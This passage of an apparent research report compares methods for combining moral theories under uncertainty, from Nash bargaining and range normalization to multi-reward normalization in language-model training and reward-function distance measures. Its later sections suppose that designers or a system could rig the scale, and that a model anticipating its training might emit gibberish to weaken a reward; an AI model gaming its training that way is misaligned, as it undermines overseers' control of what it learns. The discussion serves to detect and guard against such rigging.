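It seems obvious that the rat experiment should not affect how Abdullah chooses among the other options. Suppose his credences are equal. Without the experiment, both range normalization and the Nash solution, measured from the worst listed values, favour eradicating the disease. With it, both favour cash. The normalized values then sum to 1.14 for cash and 1.11 for eradicating the disease, and the Nash products are 60 × 10 = 600 and 65 × 9 = 585, respectively. If both methods use only the frontier, the experiment has no effect on either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the two approaches are roughly on a par here.

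An impossible outcome on the frontier can still affect the bargain. The outcome worth 0.5 on theory 1 and 10 on theory 2 dominates the shelter and replaces it on the frontier. Theory 1's worst frontier value then rises from 0 to 0.5, so its representative can refuse any lottery that gives the hall less than a 50% chance. The bargain now gives the hall a 70% chance instead of 40%.

Another candidate for the disagreement point is the random dictator point, which is the expected result of drawing a theory at random according to credence and doing what is best on that theory. X has no effect on this point because it isn't best on either theory. But if the impossible outcome worth 10 is on the list, it becomes the best option on theory 2. The disagreement point is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on theory 1 and 0.6 × 10 = 6 on theory 2. No real option is worth as much as 6 on theory 2, so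 the representatives can't agree on anything the city could do.

The disagreement point could also come from outside the list, such as what happens if the mayor does nothing. This default then has a great deal of influence, and impossible outcomes have none. If the donor's will gives the money to a concert hall unless the mayor decides otherwise, theory 1's representative has no reason to accept any chance of a shelter.

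*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) proposes giving each representative a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to credence. The disagreement point is what the representatives would achieve by spending their shares separately. For choices that can't be divided, a lottery instead gives each representative a chance of deciding.

This excludes impossible outcomes, because neither money nor a winning ticket can bring them about. It also allows compromise. Suppose ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and the rescuer is evenly split between a theory that values all the animals equally and one that values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Saving the canaries is worth 20 on the first theory and 5 on the second, and saving the giraffes is worth 10 on both. Tossing a coin to decide which group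 to save has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. But leaving both shafts alone saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, which is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives would agree to that.

The representatives have no such compromise in the mayor's case, so the hall keeps its 40% chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider skipping the lottery and choosing the option most likely to win it, which here is the shelter. They disagree about whether this is necessary. In a trolley case where the lottery would give a 10% chance of pushing a man to his death, one of them finds randomizing plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive.

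### When a better impossible outcome helps

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution. They replaced Nash's independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom (Kıbrıs, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, 2008). The monotonicity axiom requires that a bargainer not end up worse off when more agreements become possible and the best results open to the other bargainers stay the same.

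Their solution gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could have hoped for. If b₁ and b₂ are the best values open to the two parties, it requires

(u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂)

and picks the best agreement that meets this condition. The original version ignores credences. With only the hall and the shelter, and a disagreement point worth 0 on both theories, each gets a probability of 1/2.

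Suppose the mayor uses the impossible outcome, worth 10 on theory 2, to set that theory's ideal but still chooses only among real options. Theory 2's value then has to be ten times theory 1's. The two values sum to 1, so theory 2's value is 10/11 and the shelter's chance rises from 50% to about 91%.

The same addition increases theory 2's influence under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because theory 2 is now further from its ideal, but reduces it under range normalization, because theory 2's range is now larger. An adviser who wants the shelter therefore has a reason to invent a paradise for animals if the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is used. Under range normalization, the same invention would help the hall.

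Unchosen options can plausibly count in a negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Luce and Raiffa's suggestion that a person's best possible result affects their "levels of aspiration". Somebody who gives up a real chance of a large gain may have a claim to something in return, but they haven't given up anything if the gain was never possible.

### One decision or many

Even if nobody can add impossible outcomes, the result of bargaining may depend on which real decisions the representatives consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory.

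| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the representatives bargain over each choice separately, there are only two options each time, so Jenny should toss a coin for each. The expected value is then 0 on both theories. If they bargain over both choices together, they agree that she should let two die and reduce extinction risk. This gives each representative their way on the choice that matters more to them, and it is worth 9 on both theories.

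This resembles the mistake of rescaling values separately on each menu. Expected choiceworthiness with a fixed scale avoids it, as long as the theories treat the choices as separate issues. If the values in the table are on a common scale, letting two die and reducing extinction risk each win by 19 to 1, whether Jenny makes the two choices together or separately.

An adviser could exploit small worlds by proposing an unpopular project. Suppose the council could build a road through a nature reserve, worth 0.1 on theory 1 and −5 on theory 2, and that the disagreement point takes each theory's worst value on the frontier. If the mayor considers the road separately, the road and the hall each have a 40% chance. If the mayor considers the two decisions together, the council is certain to build the hall and not the road, which is better on both theories than two separate lotteries. But the shelter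 had a 60% chance before anyone proposed the road, and now it has none. Removing impossible outcomes from the list doesn't prevent this, because the road is possible.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the representatives should bargain over all the plans the decision-maker can decide on now. Jenny can easily make both her choices together, so she should let two die and reduce extinction risk. She can't plan the rest of her life in detail, so the representatives don't need to consider everything she will ever do. The principle is sensible, but it makes the right choice depend on how much a person can plan at once. A mayor who can keep ten decisions in mind might have to build the hall, when a mayor who can keep fewer in mind should hold a lottery.

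Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, sees small worlds as a reminder that decisions are complicated rather than as an objection in principle. Plant imagines a student choosing a career and deciding where to donate. Splitting a career between two causes is impractical, but the student could work for one and give more money to the other. As Plant says, planning one's life is already difficult for someone with no moral doubts. But someone with a single theory can use the same values however they divide up their decisions, whereas bargaining over a smaller set of decisions can change how much influence each theory has.

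Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Besides the problem of small worlds, their main objection was that the Nash solution can't distinguish a compromise from a gamble. Someone torn between poverty and animal welfare may want to split a donation between them. If each theory's value is proportional to the money spent, the Nash solution treats the split as no better than a weighted coin toss for the whole amount. Most people who want to split their donations would probably not be satisfied with a coin toss. In the 2024 version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reached a milder verdict, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

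Plant tentatively prefers bargaining, mainly because it resists fanaticism. Plant finds it reasonable to choose a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives over saving one life for certain. But Plant does not find it reasonable to choose a guaranteed religious conversion over saving that life when the conversion is worth a billion lives only according to a religion one thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If representatives receive resources in proportion to credence, the religion's representative has almost nothing to bargain with. This resistance to fanaticism depends on dividing resources that way, though. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome on each theory, a bad enough impossible outcome can let a theory with 1% credence decide everything.

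Plant also acknowledges that bargaining can discourage a person from studying moral philosophy, which can help them find out which theory is right. Each representative is already certain of their own theory, so one who expects to lose credence from the study would oppose it, however much the person might learn.

### Measuring from everyone's favourites

The random dictator can also set a scale for adding up values without any bargaining, as Armstrong proposes in *best utility normalisation method to date*. This method resembles max-mean, but replaces the average policy with a random draw from the theories' favourite policies, weighted by credence. It divides each theory's values by the difference between the value the theory gives its best policy and the expected value it gives this draw.

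With only the hall and the shelter, the draw is worth 0.4 on theory 1 and 0.6 on theory 2. These are 0.6 and 0.4 below the theories' best values, respectively, so the effective weights are 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the shelter wins. X is not the best option on either theory, so adding it has no effect, however bad it is.

The impossible outcome worth 0.5 on theory 1 and 10 on theory 2 does have an effect, because it becomes theory 2's favourite. The draw is then worth 0.7 on theory 1 and 6 on theory 2, leaving gaps of 0.3 and 4. The weights become

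theory 1: 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33

theory 2: 0.6 / 4 = 0.15

and the city builds the hall. The outcome doesn't need to be nearly this good. Anything worth more than 1.125 on theory 2 reverses the decision, provided that it is still worth 0.5 on theory 1.

This happens partly because theory 2's favourite also affects theory 1's scale. Suppose someone adds an option that the bequest could never pay for, a large shelter with a nearly full-sized concert hall attached. If this combined building is worth 0.9 on theory 1 and 1.1 on theory 2, theory 1's gap falls to 0.06 and its weight rises to about 6.7, against 1.4 for theory 2, so the real hall wins easily. Under range normalization, the same addition would leave the shelter ahead by 0.55 to 0.40.

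If the attached hall were full-sized, theory 1's gap would be zero and its weight infinite. Armstrong argues that this is less alarming than it sounds, because a gap of zero means that every theory's favourite policy is also best according to the theory with infinite weight. One can therefore follow that theory and still pick any of the others' favourites. The argument fails if one of those favourites is impossible. The city can't build the combined project, so giving theory 1 infinite weight would mean building the hall.

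The table compares the probability that the bargaining rules and this method assign to the hall. The mayor can choose only the hall, the shelter or a lottery between them, but an impossible outcome can affect disagreement points, ideals and scales.

| Method | Hall and shelter only | With X | With the outcome worth 10 on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, disagreement point fixed at 0 on both theories | 40% | 40% | 40% |
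| Nash, from the worst listed values | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Nash, from the worst values on the frontier | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Nash, from the random dictator point | 40% | 40% | No agreement |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, unweighted, disagreement point fixed at 0 | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Random dictator normalization | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Another problem with random dictator normalization, which Armstrong identified, is that it counts credence twice. A theory with a high credence usually does well in the draw, so its gap is small and its weight is large. The method then multiplies that weight by the credence. In the mayor's case, theory 2 is 1.5 times as probable as theory 1, but its final weight is 2.25 times as large, which is 1.5 squared. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio of final weights would be 81 instead of 9.

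The same thing happens when several theories agree. Suppose ten theories are equally probable, and nine favour one option while the tenth favours another. Together, the nine have 81 times the weight of the tenth. Armstrong considered some obvious fixes but found that they all had problems with continuity, meaning that tiny changes in the inputs could make the weights jump.

### The value of a dollar

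A participant in the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory, to stop remote possibilities from determining behaviour. No amount of money the city could spend would put herds on Mars, so X has no effect on the scale.

Suppose an extra $10,000, spent as well as possible, would add 0.01 in value on theory 1 and 0.02 on theory 2. The gap of 1 between the hall and the shelter is then worth $1,000,000 on theory 1 and $500,000 on theory 2. Weighting these amounts by credence gives $400,000 in favor of the hall and $300,000 in favor of the shelter, so the hall is chosen.

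This scale depends on what else money can buy. If the best animal charity closed and the next best use of $10,000 added only 0.01 on theory 2, the gap on theory 2 would be worth $1,000,000, and the shelter would win by $600,000 to $400,000. The closure has nothing to do with the choice between the hall and the shelter, but it is a real event that anyone can check.

Armstrong objected that the value of a dollar is only a local property of a utility function, so two very similar functions could get very different weights. The participant answered that most real decisions concern local changes, which makes a local scale reasonable.

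The method gives strange results for theories on which money hardly matters. Suppose $10,000 adds only 0.000001 units of value on a theory concerned with keeping promises. A difference of one unit on that theory is then worth $10 billion, so even with a credence of 1% it counts for $100 million. If money makes no difference, the method requires dividing by zero. The participant suggested using a broad basket of resources instead, such as a small share of everything one owns. They also weren't very worried about giving a high weight to a theory on which extra resources add nothing, because it probably wouldn't require any resources. But a theory on which money doesn't matter can still forbid many actions, and its high weight would then decide whether to do them.

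The participant later found a more basic mistake. Suppose each theory values only its own cause, and measures value by the logarithm of the money spent on it. The less a cause receives, the more its theory values an extra dollar. The method divides the theory's weight by that value, so the weight falls and the cause should receive still less. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6 and an equal split to begin with, the shares become 40% and 60%, then about 31% and 69%, then 23% and 77%, with the first theory's share continuing to shrink toward zero. The participant still considered the method sane for learning what a person values, but not for moral uncertainty.

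The participant made the same mistake in another proposal, which divided each theory's values by the gap between its best policy and the policy actually followed. If the actual policy were nearly as good by a theory's standards as its best one, the gap would be small and the theory's weight very large. Measuring how far the actual policy is above a theory's worst policy, or above some default "as in Nash", would correct this, but someone would then have to choose the worst policy or the default.

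## Guarding an AI system that combines values

An AI system that adds up several value functions may use one scale for millions of decisions, so anyone who distorts that scale distorts all of them. A mayor decides about only one bequest, and a sceptical councillor can check the adviser's list of outcomes by hand. If a program writes the AI system's list, fewer people are in a position to notice a distortion.

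### Who could rig the system

The designer has the same opportunity as the mayor's adviser, because the designer chooses the outcomes or policies over which the system measures each theory's spread.

Someone who supplies a value function may be unable to add outcomes, but still chooses the values. With X on the list, supporters of the shelter who supply theory 2 could get their way by misreporting X's value. Watching a system that follows theory 2 alone would not expose them, because X never happens and the true and false versions of the theory lead to the same choices. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalization it considers sometimes gives a supplier a reason to lie, so removing X would not end the temptation. But suppliers would then have to lie about an outcome that can happen, which gives people a chance of catching them.

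A system that proposes hypotheses or plans can also distort its own scale if the normalization covers everything it proposes. A proposal then affects the weights even if the system later rejects it. Even without any intent to deceive, a search program that is better at inventing ways to harm animals than ways to spoil concerts would widen theory 2's range every time it ran.

Whoever writes the list can exploit it too, which a comment on that post called "adversarial enumeration". An agent that might face any of twenty situations, with four actions available in each, has 4²⁰ policies, or about 1.1 trillion. Nobody can list them all, so a person or program has to pick some, and a dishonest one can change the result by choosing which policies to include, even if all of them are real.

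For example, suppose the city has many possible sites, and the adviser lists one full-sized hall, forty-nine half-sized halls and fifty shelters, each on a different site. A half-sized hall is worth 0.5 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. Theory 1's standard deviation is then about 0.26 and theory 2's is 0.5, so under variance normalization the full-sized hall beats the shelter by 1.54 to 1.20. If the adviser instead listed fifty full-sized halls and fifty shelters, the shelter would win by 1.20 to 0.80. The winner changes even though every policy on both lists is available and every value is accurate.

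Range normalization gives the same answer for both lists. Variance normalization does too if the three kinds of building get equal weight, and the shelter then wins by 1.27 to 0.98. But someone has to decide what counts as a kind of building, and random sampling would only move that decision to whoever writes the sampling program.

Another comment in the discussion suggested postponing most of the problem. Each theory could control a share of the resources for now, and the system would leave most of the negotiation until people understand aggregation better. This limits how much anyone can gain by rigging today's list. It doesn't help with decisions that can't wait, and the system still needs a way to set the theories' shares.

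### Moral theories in reinforcement learning

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built the first working implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning, which they describe in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. Their agent moves around a small grid where a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. It can divert the trolley towards one bystander, and in some versions it can push a large man onto the tracks. The agent divides its credence between a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm that the agent causes.

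One of their methods, variance voting, measures each theory's spread as

σᵢ² = average over states s of (1/k) Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

Here k is the number of actions, Qᵢ(s, a) is the future value on theory i of taking action a in state s, and μᵢ(s) is the average of these values over the actions. The agent takes the action with the highest sum, over the theories, of credence × (Qᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ. Future value depends on what the agent does next, so the method calculates Qᵢ on the assumption that the agent will keep following the compromise policy. When Ecoffet and Lehman instead calculated each theory's values as if the agent would follow that theory alone from then on, the agent often lied to a guard to reach the large man and then didn't push him. Both theories rank lying and then not pushing below some other available course.

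The average covers only the states that the agent encounters. The reason comes from an imagined vote, in which every theory has the same budget to spend over an episode and a vote costs the square of its size. The votes must also be a rescaled version of the theory's real values. Subtracting the mean makes the votes as cheap as possible without affecting the outcome, and dividing by σᵢ then uses up the budget exactly. Since a theory spends its budget only in states that come up, only those states enter the formula. (The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, which is a strong simplification, because the votes help to determine where the agent goes.)

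This rule excludes X because the agent never reaches a state where it could cause X, but it includes every action available in the states the agent does reach, even those it never takes. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate the problem by adding a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. In the table, n is the number of people on the main track.

| Action | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory |
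|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −n | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

Neither theory ever favours doomsday, but adding it in many cases made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. To see why, we can simplify the whole problem to a single choice in which the number of people on the track is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, as in training. Adding doomsday raises the ratio of the utilitarian standard deviation to the deontological one from about 5.2 to about 31. With ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley then rises from about 37% to about 78%.

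Ecoffet and Lehman call this a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in this report's terms it is a failure of menu independence, because doomsday is on the menu. One could remove doomsday as a dominated option, but they point out that it would no longer be dominated if a third theory favoured it, however low that theory's credence.

The paper's other method, Nash voting, avoids this problem. It is named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory and is different from Nash's bargaining solution. A separate neural network represents each theory and learns to spend a budget of votes to gain as much value as possible according to that theory. Doomsday had no effect on the result, presumably because no network needs to spend votes against an action that no theory supports.

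Nash voting has other faults. In a single decision, the more probable theory wins however little it has at stake, because each network uses its whole budget. It also misses compromises. In one test, the agent could divert the trolley towards two people, which was the second-best option on both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose this. Training was often unstable too. Rigging could also come from inside the system. Ecoffet and Lehman raise the possibility, which they didn't test, that a network might steer the agent into situations where another theory has a great deal at stake, so that the other network uses up its budget.

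Variance voting can also fail to settle on a scale. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's examples, the agent first chooses between an action worth 100 on theory 1 and another worth 100 on theory 2. Each leads to a different second choice. If the agent picks theory 2's action, theory 1's values are close together in the second choice, so theory 1's average variance is 1,252 and theory 2's is 1,300. The smaller variance gives theory 1 slightly more weight, and with equal credences the agent switches to theory 1's action. That leads to a second choice with the theories' roles swapped, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. They expect that an agent able to randomize would settle on choosing each action half the time.

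### Training language models with several rewards

Since 2025, several groups have used a similar normalization to train language models, for practical reasons. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question. A program scores each answer with a reward, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

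Developers often want several things at once, such as correct answers in a set format and under a certain length. The simplest approach is to add a reward for each and normalize the sum. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rewards that vary most then dominate. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the theorem gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Normalizing each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71. This is equal say again, applied to the list of sampled answers.

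Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate into Japanese, rewarding it for accuracy and readability. Under ordinary GRPO, which does not normalize the two rewards separately, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalization, accuracy was 0.66 and readability 0.69. A language model judge preferred these translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

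Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward within the group in the same way, then normalize the total across a whole batch of questions. They were concerned that summing the rewards first discards information. If a question has two answers and one earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. In tests on using software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7% and 76.3% of the time, respectively. Other papers have adopted the method, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which uses it to train a model that searches for information.

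Later results are more mixed. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect multiplies each reward by its chosen weight divided by its standard deviation within the group. This quotient is an effective weight in which the designer's weight replaces the credence. A reward that hardly varies therefore gains influence, but one that doesn't vary at all drops out.

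The following group of eight answers to a maths question shows how much this can matter. One reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the other rates clarity from 0 to 1. Both have the same weight.

| Answers | Correctness | Clarity | Advantage if summed first | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct answers | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| One wrong answer, slightly clearer | 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.65 |
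| Three other wrong answers | 0 | 0.90 | −1.02 | −1.38 |

Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap between right and wrong becomes 2. Clarity has a standard deviation of only about 0.013, so a gap of 0.04 becomes about 3.02. Training then pushes the model hardest towards a wrong answer. A gap of 0.01 in clarity would have given the same result, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. (Some programs divide by seven instead of eight when computing the variance, which reduces all the advantages by the same proportion.)

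The distortion is smaller when every reward is all-or-nothing. Olaleye and colleagues note that in groups of four, the standard deviation of such a reward can only be 0.50 or 0.58, if it isn't zero. It can vary more in groups of eight. There, after dividing by the standard deviation, the gap between earning the reward and not earning it is 2 if half the answers earn it and about 3.02 if only one does.

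Adding correlated rewards causes another distortion, because it counts whatever they have in common more than once. Someone who gets two near-copies of a reward accepted, each at full weight, almost doubles its influence. Splitting a moral theory doesn't have this effect, because the copies divide the theory's credence between them. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for overlap, but their correction can make a weight negative. In one of their experiments, the rewards for correctness and format were almost perfectly correlated and had weights of 1 and 0.3. Training lowered the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13.

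*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, records four attempts at normalizing rewards separately, none of which beat a simpler baseline. It attributes this to the method diluting the signal from correctness. One of the four runs ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the attempts are weak evidence against normalization in general. The book recommends counting side rewards only when an answer is correct.

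Liu and colleagues also recommend giving the reward for an easier goal only when a harder one is met. They found that adjusting the weights alone did not reliably set priorities. For example, cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, accuracy under GDPO on AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. In the group of eight above, the same condition would give every wrong answer a clarity score of zero, so the slightly clearer one would lose its advantage.

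### When the model's own answers set the scale

A group contains only answers the model wrote, so outcomes the model never produces don't affect the scale. Nobody has to list outcomes or judge which are possible. But the model's behaviour determines how much each reward counts.

Suppose one of the three other wrong answers in the table had been gibberish, with a clarity of 0 instead of 0.90. The standard deviation of clarity would rise to about 0.30, so the clarity gap of 0.04 would shrink from 3.02 standard deviations to about 0.13. The correct answers would then have a total advantage of 1.36, and the slightly clearer wrong answer would have −0.51. The gibberish reverses the order of the other answers, just as X does for the mayor. This improves the result here, but in another case it could protect a bad answer by shrinking a difference in reward that ought to count.

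A model that could anticipate its training might use this to weaken a reward. None of these papers reports a model doing so, and training strongly discourages the gibberish itself, which has a total advantage of about −3.6.

The opposite problem arises when all eight answers are wrong. Correctness then has no spread, so the tiny difference in clarity determines every advantage, whether the program normalizes the rewards separately or sums them first. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that rarely succeed at long tasks and identifies groups in which every attempt fails as the extreme case. A very small side reward then supplies nearly all the variation, and normalization magnifies it. The paper traces the damage to dividing by the standard deviation, since runs that only subtracted the mean avoided the catastrophic result.

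Dropping the division doesn't always solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues did so while still summing the rewards, their 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the required format, scoring 0% on it. Dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies random error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the random error in each training step has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Other things being equal, a standard deviation ten times smaller makes this limit a hundred times higher.

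The scale also changes as the model improves. In one training run, *SAW* (2026) found that variation in correctness, relative to its average, fell almost to zero early on, while variation in format stayed much higher. If each reward were normalized separately, the rate at which the two rewards trade off would change even if the designer kept the weights fixed.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, try to correct for progress by reducing the weight of a reward that is close to its maximum. They multiply the weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward, rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1, and the designer chooses γ. Their method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons.

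But the designer sets the highest possible value, so an impossible outcome can still affect the weighting. Suppose clarity averages 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is 1. The factor is then 0.1. If the designer sets the maximum at 2, although no answer can score above 1, the factor becomes 0.55 and clarity counts five and a half times as much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical room for improvement may differ from the room for improvement in practice.

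A designer could avoid most of these shifts by measuring each reward's spread once, on a fixed set of reference answers, and keeping the result. The model's current answers would then have no effect on the weights. But somebody could rig the reference set, just as they could rig the mayor's list.

### Comparing reward functions at impossible transitions

Impossible outcomes also come up in the related problem of measuring how similar two reward functions are. A designer might need to do this to check whether a learned value function matches the intended one, or whether two suppliers have submitted the same function under different names. Training an agent on each function and comparing the results is slow and can be dangerous, so it helps to compare the functions directly.

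A direct comparison of reward functions has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, such as the unit of reward and shaping. Shaping adds a bonus for moving towards a goal and takes it back for moving away, which changes the reward for almost every transition (a move from one state to another) without changing which policy is best.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a measure that handles both. EPIC first removes shaping by adding and subtracting average rewards. It then uses the correlation between the two functions, which doesn't depend on their units, to calculate a distance from 0 to 1. To compute the averages, EPIC pairs states at random, so it includes transitions that could never happen.

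Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Such a transition never appears in the data from which a reward function is learned, so the value the function assigns to it is likely to be arbitrary. In one test, they compared the true reward with a function that was equivalent to it on every possible transition but random noise on the impossible ones. The distance between the two under EPIC, a method for comparing reward functions, was 0.642, although agents trained on the altered function did at least as well as those trained on the true one.

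The error can also make a bad function look better than a good one. In a robot-arm task, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.165 for a function learned from preferences and 0.182 for one learned from direct ratings. But agents trained on the first earned 32.8 on average, compared with 82.3 for the second.

Wulfe and colleagues therefore proposed DARD, which uses a model of the environment to pick transitions that are at least close to possible. DARD gave the function with random noise a distance of zero and ranked the two learned functions correctly. But it needs an accurate model, and it is sensitive to noise where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards. Wulfe and colleagues also concede that EPIC has an advantage if the environment might change, because a transition that is impossible now may matter later, and two functions that disagree about it really are different.

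Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances between reward functions for a particular environment and say that unreachable states "can simply be removed". A small distance guarantees that optimizing one function instead of the other can't do much harm. They prove that EPIC does not guarantee this under their definition of harm. STARC distances must be recalculated whenever the environment changes.

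Even a complete description of what is possible may not be enough, because the data usually cover only part of it. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider a ten-by-ten grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, of which an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. They find that EPIC and DARD are both highly sensitive to transitions missing from the data, and propose a measure that takes extra averages to reduce this sensitivity.

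These measures compare value functions without adding them up, so they can't determine which outcomes should set a common scale. But they do give another reason to leave out impossible outcomes when a system has learned its value functions from data. Theory 2 implies that suffering herds on Mars would be terrible, but a learned version of theory 2 might give them almost any value, and that value would set the scale for every real choice.

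### A checking procedure

The results so far suggest six checks for a system that combines values, though these checks are not established practice. The test case is the mayor's choice under range normalization, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6. The adviser has proposed adding X and the rocket company's plan, which has a claimed 6% chance of putting miserable herds on Mars.

The first check is to record how reachable each outcome is by naming a policy that could bring it about, its probability of success, and who estimated that probability. The hall and the shelter pass easily. No policy leads to X. For the herds, there is a policy with an estimated 6% chance of success, but the estimate comes from the company that wants the contract.

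Next, the council should fix the rule for the list and the measure of spread before anyone sees the theories' values. It might decide to list only available policies and measure spread by the range of their values, which would exclude X before anyone knows how it would affect the result. This works best for learned value functions, whose values are hard to guess. It works less well for theory 2, because an adviser can tell without seeing the numbers that outcomes in which animals suffer will score badly.

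The third check is to recompute the decision with each barely reachable outcome removed in turn. With the rocket plan on the list, theory 2's range is 1.54 and the hall wins by 0.40 to 0.39. Without it, the shelter wins by 0.60 to 0.40, so the decision depends on one doubtful estimate. The check should also remove all such outcomes together. If the adviser had listed two rocket companies with identical plans, removing only one would leave the range at 1.54 and the decision unchanged.

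One way to test the measure is to duplicate entries in the list of outcomes, which should not change the result. Duplication doesn't change it under range normalization, but can under variance normalization. For example, under variance normalization the shelter wins if the list includes two mild Martian outcomes, one worth 0 and the other 1 on theory 2, but adding a copy of each makes the hall win. The result then depends on how finely somebody divided up the list.

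The council should also publish how extreme an impossible outcome would have to be to reverse the choice. In the mayor's case, the threshold is −0.5 on theory 2. This is close to the values already on the list, so the decision is easy to rig, and the council should check any added outcome carefully.

Finally, the system should log every change of scale. The log for this case might look like this.

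| Change | Theory 1's range | Theory 2's range | Effective weights | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council lists hall and shelter | 1 | 1 | 0.40 and 0.60 | Shelter |
| Adviser adds X | 1 | 10 | 0.40 and 0.06 | Hall |
| Checker removes X | 1 | 1 | 0.40 and 0.60 | Shelter |
| Adviser adds rocket plan | 1 | 1.54 | 0.40 and 0.39 | Hall |

A log for language-model training would record the standard deviation of each reward in every group. For the eight answers to the maths question, it would show an effective weight of 2 for correctness and about 76 for clarity, which would be a warning sign if the two weights had been set equal.

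The procedure has large gaps. Doomsday and poisoning the city's dogs both pass the first check, because the agent can bring them about whenever it likes. The third check removes only what is barely reachable, so both stay on the list. The adviser's forty-nine half-sized halls are all real options too. Copying every entry on that list doesn't change the proportions, so the duplication check would reveal the adviser's trick only if the checker copied some kinds of building and not others.

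The checks also examine only what is on the list, so they can't detect a policy that the designer left out. They don't guard against false values for real outcomes. They also treat reachability as independent of what the system does, but a capable system can change it. A system that funded rocket research could raise the herds' chance of success from 6% to 20%, which would reduce theory 2's influence without any change to the list.
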